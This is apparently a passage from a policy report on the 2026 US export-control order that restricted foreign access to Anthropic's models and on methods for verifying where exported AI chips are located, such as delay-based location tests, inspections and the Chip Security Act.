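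Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often sent them to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

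Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods might be diverted to military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying that regulation to all foreign persons worldwide.

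It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. The November rule on rented chips avoids this problem by licensing the hardware, but a foreign user of Claude receives no hardware.

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been controlling, and the choice affects who would need a licence:

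- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mainly affect employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. Anthropic could then comply by blocking those answers and keep serving foreign customers.
- **All access.** This is what the order restricted. To justify it, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were not good enough, which is why the dispute about the jailbreak mattered legally.

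Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

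### How access came back

Mythos returned first, on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex to his letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide the next day.

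By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, DW reported.

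The licence order also affected other developers. An executive order of 2 June had invited them to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly made this voluntary. After the Anthropic letter, a developer had to consider what might happen if it declined. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request but without a formal order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

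### The weights control that nobody enforced

American export rules already contained a control on model weights when Lutnick wrote his letter. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created it, under classification number 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, so an American company would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to a foreign customer, but not to post them publicly online.

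A published threshold lets a developer work out in advance whether it needs a licence, which nobody could have done from the June letter. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about a tenth of the threshold compute, and a model distilled from a stronger one can gain skills that its own training compute doesn't reflect.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main obligations took effect, but the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. On that date, according to Holland & Knight, the new rule on rented computing removed 4E091 and a companion provision that extended it to some foreign-made weights. The control would not have done what Lutnick wanted anyway, because people who use Claude over the internet never receive its weights.

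### Licensing something that can be copied

A chip licence names a buyer and a quantity, which customs officers and inspectors can check. But someone with one licensed copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more, and none of them has to go through customs.

| | Chip | Copy of the weights | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign user receives | A machine | A file | Answers |
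| Can customs stop it? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a licence limit the quantity? | Yes | Not reliably, since the holder can copy the file | Yes, by account or amount of use |
| Can the seller take it back? | Rarely | No | It can end access within hours, but the user keeps past answers |

A licence for weights is therefore only as safe as the least careful recipient. Suppose 100 institutions each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one copy leaks is

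1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

and one leak can supply everybody. If one of 100 chip buyers diverts its servers, the black market gains only that buyer's servers.

Hosting the model avoids most of this, because the institutions log in to it instead of holding its files. Anthropic showed in June that it could cut off every user within hours, which no chipmaker could do with chips already abroad. But a licence that admits Japanese users and excludes Chinese ones requires Anthropic to tell them apart, and the fraudulent accounts that distillers allegedly used show how hard that is. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. That might let it comply with another order without cutting off everyone, but honest users would hand over more personal data, and resellers could still pass the check with forged documents.

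Even a perfectly enforced licence achieves little if people can download a foreign model that is nearly as good. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could use them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the release as a response to the order. Training such a model takes far longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising, though the advertising was still effective. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also available at $3.48 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable, according to Gordon (2026), and DeepSeek estimated that it was only three to six months behind the best models.

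A few months' delay matters more for hacking than for office work. In July, Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model on the main exploit test, but it was still far behind the best closed models. Withholding a model like Mythos might therefore give defenders time to fix their software. If Fable's safeguards mostly worked, withholding it mainly pushed programmers and businesses to other suppliers.

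### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict exports of something that anyone can copy. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, arguing that adversaries could otherwise communicate in secret. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software. American companies lobbied against the controls, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

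An export licence cannot retrieve an open-weight model that people around the world have already downloaded, just as it cannot retrieve encryption software. But a frontier model is harder to reproduce and run, because both training and running it take far more hardware. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, and an ordinary computer could run it.

The comparison with encryption software fails for a hosted model. An encryption program kept working on the user's own computer whatever the US government later decided, whereas Claude stays on machines that Anthropic controls or rents. Tech Policy Press points out that the disputes of the 1990s established the government's power to control intangible code. But those powers were designed for one party sending an identifiable item to another, not for a service that anyone can use at any time.

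Satellite navigation, which Woodward and Rogoyski also discuss, is a closer parallel. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If hosted models follow the same pattern, the United States can cut off access whenever it likes, but each cutoff gives other countries another reason to build or adopt an alternative.

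### The case for and against such orders

The best argument for these orders is their speed. BIS took more than two years to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, whereas Anthropic withdrew two models on the day it received the letter. Commerce had to deal with only one company, which controlled every copy it knew of. Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort. Some emergency power of this kind seems necessary, because a government that learns a model can help people attack banks or power grids cannot wait for Congress.

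Much of the harm fell on allies. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Cybersecurity workers had lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could keep using whatever models they already had.

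The order was also badly targeted. The letter restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Russian spy. If the safeguards were unsafe, Commerce needed them fixed for everyone, and if it was concerned about a particular foreign partner, it could have named that partner. Semafor reported that officials were worried about Mythos reaching organisations too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) thinks the worldwide reach was probably a side effect of using export law, the only tool immediately available, rather than an attempt to cut off Europe.

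Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress objected that the government was withholding the model while letting China buy chips to develop its own version. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes him calling this "a gift to China". Chips do give a buyer a more lasting benefit than access to a model, because Anthropic can end that access at any time.

Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the order locked most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born. That overstates the number locked out, since many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But even a much smaller group of excluded engineers could include people needed to repair the safeguards, and Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for their exemption.

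Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, criticised the government for making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for restricting models. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under such a law. Commerce could do part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which capabilities worry it, it could publish a temporary control with technical limits that apply to every developer, using a classification reserved for new technologies.

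## Checking where chips are: location tests, inspections and audits

Nvidia cannot cut off a chip's users after delivery the way Anthropic cut off Claude's users. Some engineers and members of Congress want chips to report their location, so that investigators no longer have to work it out from documents, payments and tips.

### How reply times limit distance

The main method, delay-based location, uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

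1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied and that the reply is new.
4. The server measures the round trip and works out how far away the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to go there and back, so

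greatest distance = 200 km × round trip in ms ÷ 2

A reply within 5 ms means the chip is within 500 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would take at least about 26 ms to answer a server in Singapore. Having another computer in Singapore answer for the chip would not help, because that computer does not have the key and would have to send the random number to Hong Kong and wait for the signed reply.

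A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot shorten the time the signal spends travelling. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. For example, a smuggled chip in Shenzhen could avoid detection by a landmark server in Hong Kong by waiting 50 ms before each reply. A better rule is to register each chip at a site and require it to answer quickly from there.

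Detours and queues delay ordinary internet traffic, so a chip in its declared location sometimes replies late, and the server has to allow for this. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could exploit private fibre lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. Such a line avoids the detours and queues, but not the 26 ms. A chip using one could pass a test by a Singapore server that accepts replies within 30 ms, but would fail if the limit were 10 ms. The 10 ms limit covers peninsular Malaysia and excludes all of mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. Even radio signals, which travel through air at about 300 km per ms, faster than light in fibre, could cover only 1,500 km each way in 10 ms.

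The test also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could sign replies while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so one stolen key would hide only one chip, but a flaw in how a whole generation of chips stores its keys could let smugglers hide thousands. The landmark servers need protection too, because anyone who controls one can fake its timings.

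A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, so the test misses chips in crates, which is how smugglers move them. It would not have directly detected the boxed servers in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. A deadline would help. If a buyer had to switch on and register its chips within, say, 90 days of delivery, a continued lack of replies would be a reason to visit and to stop further sales. Megaspeed's explanation that its chips were in storage would then have been usable for only three months.

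Engineers have tested the method on real H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the demonstration successful, and Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, but neither gives the error in kilometres. Without that figure, it is hard to know how strict a limit honest data centres could meet.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 10 December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story. Customers could choose whether to install it. The Standard's version, under the same headline, said the software would use time delay. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) said the software was expected to appear first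 on Blackwell chips.

Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. The data-centre operator installs a small program on each server. The program reads the chips' temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, it also collects measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with a key held on the chip. Nvidia compares these measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or fail.

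Passing the signed check shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware responded, but not where the chip is. Nvidia's technical description says operators can view their chips by the site where they enrolled them, and it does not mention a delay test. The company may have added one since or be keeping the details private. Hopper chips can run the monitoring program but do not support the signed check. This is a serious gap because most of the American smuggling prosecutions involve Hoppers such as the H100 and H200.

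On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The operators would use it to verify their chips' identity and location during BIS audits. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). By then it covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported.

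Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify location in the audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also did not say what would happen to an operator that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. An operator controls the server, so it can remove the program. Nvidia would then have to notice that chips it had sold were no longer reporting, which requires a list of every serial number and its buyer. Its best sanction would probably be to refuse to sell more chips to an operator that could not explain the missing reports.

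The requirement would have helped most with a company like Megaspeed, which rented out computing power. It would have missed Hao Global, the Texas company in the Houston case, because Hao Global was American and posed as an ordinary buyer. It might also have missed Flying Tiger Tech, the trading firm in the Keelung case.

### A proposal to put a radio in the chip

In *5G CATS* (2026), Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues propose a location test that the operator could not uninstall. A chipmaker would put a 5G radio, the secret key and a hardware lock in the same package as the processor. A licensed phone company, rather than the chip's owner, would run a private 5G base station at each approved data centre to serve as the landmark. The test would then bypass the server's software and network equipment, which the owner could tamper with and which make reply times less predictable.

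The researchers simulated 1,000 checks in each of 20 radio cells and set the time limit so that an honest chip would fail about one check in 1,000. The limit was 5.72 ms, while the fastest honest reply took 3.11 ms, which left a smuggler about 2.6 ms to spare. A signal can make a round trip over about 100 km of fibre in each spare millisecond, so a diverted chip could be up to roughly 260 km away and still sometimes pass. On ordinary 5G, honest reply times varied by 39 ms, enough to hide a move of more than 3,900 km by the same formula.

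The table shows how often a chip failed when a smuggler connected it to an approved base station through a fibre link.

| Length of the fibre link | Failed checks, ordinary 5G | Failed checks, proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

The proposed system would easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China. Shorter distances are harder to detect from a single reply, since a chip 50 km away failed only about 1% of checks. The researchers therefore count failures over time and flag a chip that fails nine of its last 1,000 checks. That rule caught 14 of 20 chips at 50 km and all 20 at 100 km, without flagging any correctly located chips.

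A location test that wrongly fails compliant chips once in 1,000 checks would produce about 100 false alarms a day if it checked 100,000 such chips daily. An earlier proposal would have locked a chip permanently after one failed check. When the researchers applied that rule to their results, it would have disabled 11 of the 20 compliant chips within 1,000 checks. They instead give each chip a short-term permit to compute, which it renews by passing the next check, so a compliant chip that fails once pauses only briefly.

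These results come from a simulation with one chip in each cell and no other traffic, whereas a real base station might serve thousands of chips. The simulation also left out the planned comparison with the phone company's records, which is meant to expose a fake base station. The design needs new hardware, so it would not help with chips already sold. It is a reasonable option for a future generation of chips, but the delay test over ordinary networks is much closer to being usable.

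### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Eight members of the House introduced a matching bill that would require chipmakers to include location technology in controlled chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location features.

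The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, soon after the Super Micro indictment. Accounts conflict on what the committee approved. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House's China committee said the bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification and make chipmakers report credible information about diversion. Avellar and Grunewald quote a clause requiring location verification by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law.

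But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the bill would not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. Existing business practices could count as security mechanisms, and the commerce secretary could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. The quoted clause may come from an earlier draft, or the final wording may be loose enough to fit both descriptions, which would leave Commerce to decide most of what the law meant.

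If existing practices are enough to comply, Nvidia might rely on the same customer checks and site visits that failed to establish where Megaspeed's chips were. A useful rule would need to specify how quickly and how often a chip must respond to a location check, and what happens if it doesn't.

The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the act in the final version. Negotiators had made only minimal changes to the act. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the act's chances were good. Commerce will have a year to write the reporting rules if the timetable that ZDNet Korea describes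 is kept.

### Ten methods and their ratings

In August 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, published Avellar and Grunewald's comparison of ten ways to verify chip exports. The pair chose methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year.

| Method | What happens | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | An auditor follows a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records | Relatively established | Low |
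| Site visit | Inspectors check the chips in person | Established | High |
| Fixed-camera inspection | Inspectors watch the site through installed cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner must send in a particular chip at short notice | Novel | High |
| Delay-based location | A server times the chip's signed reply | Novel | High |
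| Stricter customer checks | The seller investigates owners, directors and planned use | Established | Medium |
| Audit of customer checks | An outsider reviews whether the seller did them properly | Relatively established | Medium |
| Line-of-business check | An auditor compares the buyer's stated use with its actual business | Relatively established | Low |
| Cloud capacity audit | An auditor adds up the computing supplied to each customer | Novel | Medium |

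A "high" rating means that even a state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer could get around a "medium" method, and a buyer with moderate resources could defeat a "low" method alone. The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they say are not based on tests, so "high" does not mean a measured detection rate.

The rating for site visits seems high given the staged inspections in the Super Micro case, unless it applies only to visits done well. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checks that would have exposed the dummies, such as confirming that the equipment works. They also suggest requesting a signed reply from a powered-on chip, which is harder to fake than a serial number. This would combine a site visit with the first three steps of the delay test, and an inspector could do it without a network of landmark servers.

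Inspectors also need to know which chips a site should have. BIS's licence applications and export filings record what a buyer has received over the years, but not what it has now. BIS already requires some preapproved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending these requirements to every large buyer would give inspectors a list to check against.

Video inspections save travel but are easier to fake, especially now that AI can produce convincing video in real time. On a guided video tour, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can be placed in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. The idea of permanent cameras comes from nuclear inspections, where routine checks of particular facilities failed to reveal Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. A camera in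 Megaspeed's main data centre would likewise not have revealed an undeclared warehouse.

Random return requests would avoid much of this. BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners, pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a share f of an owner's chips is missing, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is

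1 − (1 − f)^n

Nvidia's count did not include about 37% of the processors that Megaspeed imported. If those chips had left the country, five random requests would have had a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% had left, BIS would have needed about 230 requests for the same chance.

Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more is not a great burden. One study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. But a smuggler could still meet the deadline by flying one chip back, since a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, though doing so repeatedly would be expensive and risky. Requiring a tracked courier to collect the chip from the data centre the same day would make this much harder.

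The paper-based methods are better at catching careless smugglers than careful ones. Checking a buyer's line of business would have caught Janford Realtor in the Tampa case but not Earthmade, which really was a computer company. Stricter customer checks can uncover hidden owners before a sale, but they don't show what happens to the chips afterwards. Auditing those checks makes a seller less likely to avoid learning too much about its customers.

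The November 2026 rule on rented computing made cloud capacity audits more useful. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers should share information to catch customers who split their work among several providers. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

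### What BIS can afford

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. The request covers the whole agency, not just export enforcement, and is about a tenth of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not close the gap in resources, and they also blame BIS's outdated technology.

Visiting the known sites may cost less than this suggests. If two inspectors spent three days at each of Malaysia's 55 operating data-centre projects four times a year, the visits would take 1,320 working days, or about six full-time inspectors. Travel and reports might double that. Finding undeclared sites is harder and more expensive. BIS would also still need the Malaysian government's permission.

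A delay-based system would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. That yearly cost equals the price of five to 25 B300 servers at $500,000 each. Chipmakers could cover it with a price increase too small to notice. BIS could then use the system's results to decide which sites to visit first, rather than visiting them all equally often.

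Outside auditors could do more of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. If it creates one, BIS should assign the auditors itself, even if exporters pay for the audits, because an auditor who depends on a server builder for next year's contract has a reason to be less thorough.

Rewards for informants could help cover the period when chips are in transit and cannot respond to a server. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that BIS collects as a result of their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a $140 million settlement like Cadence's, that would be $14–42 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. That is quick for a government agency, but smugglers could empty a warehouse within a week. The bill then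 went to the House.

### Back doors, privacy and lost sales

Chinese officials worry that a location feature could also be a back door, a hidden way to spy on a chip or switch it off. Beijing had already cited security when it told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips in 2025. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software cannot disable or alter a chip, and customers install it themselves and can inspect its code. This addresses the concern well for Fleet Intelligence, but a smuggler can uninstall the software because customers control it.

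That answer does not work for the 5G design, which would stop a chip that failed its checks. A Malaysian bank or hospital could reasonably ask who would control the off switch during a trade dispute, especially after the US government cut off foreign users of Claude overnight. A location test doesn't need an off switch, and reporting a missing chip and stopping further sales would achieve much of the benefit with less risk to honest owners.

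Privacy is also a fair concern, because Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a chip's location. A record of when thousands of chips are busy could reveal that a company is training a new model. But the delay test needs only the chip's identity and the time it takes to reply, so a law could require those and leave performance data optional. For most purposes, BIS also needs only an approximate location, such as within a few hundred kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, rather than an exact address.

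Chipmakers have resisted the Chip Security Act, and one worry is that customers will choose chips without tracking. Sales would probably fall only slightly while buyers have few good alternatives. The bill would apply to AMD as well as Nvidia, and Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. The objection will become stronger if Huawei starts to export chips in large numbers. Some lost sales would be a sign that tracking is working, since tracked chips should be less attractive to smugglers.

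Nvidia has become more accommodating, at least in public. In November 2026 it said it looked forward to working with Congress against smuggling. Jensen Huang presented Fleet Intelligence in his written testimony to the Senate in December, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. At the same hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, Scott asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Nvidia currently sells the chips, writes the software and receives the data, which creates a conflict of interest. BIS could reduce this conflict by running some landmark servers itself and receiving the results directly.

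In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Senator Cotton, the bill's sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof". A test that some smugglers beat can still be worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. Smugglers who need only a hair dryer and some stickers would make less money if they had to extract a key from every chip or keep flying chips back to Singapore.

### Which methods work for model weights

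Most of these methods do not work for something that can be copied. A random return request would be pointless for a file of model weights, because the holder could send back one copy and keep another. A delay test could show that a server running the model is in the right country, but it could not locate a copy stored on a hard drive.

Checks on people and organisations are easier to adapt from chips to model weights. A developer can investigate a customer before giving it the weights, and an outside auditor can check who has access, review the logs and test whether limits on outgoing data work. Rewards for informants could also help, since an outsider's tip exposed Linwei Ding at Google. Audits of cloud capacity might reveal a stolen model if someone tried to offer it to the public, though an auditor would still have to find out which model the chips were running.

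The chip's secret key also helps protect model weights. A developer can encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to chips that prove their identity, and perhaps their location. Someone who copied the encrypted file could not run it on a smuggled server. But an employee who can approve new chips could still approve the wrong ones, and the decryption key is only about 32 bytes, so a thief who gained access to it could easily copy it along with the file.
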